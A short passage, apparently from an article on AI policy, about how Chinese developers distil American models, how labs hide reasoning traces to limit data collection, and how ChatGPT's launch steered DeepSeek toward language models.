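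Withholding models would do more. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh answers to train their own models on. Anthropic and OpenAI already hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic reports that its recent measures have cut the data collected for distillation by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects the collectors to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning is less effective in programming, where customers have to see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

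Followers learn partly from the success of other developers' products. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had been considering projects including nuclear fusion and air taxis, but ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were worth pursuing.
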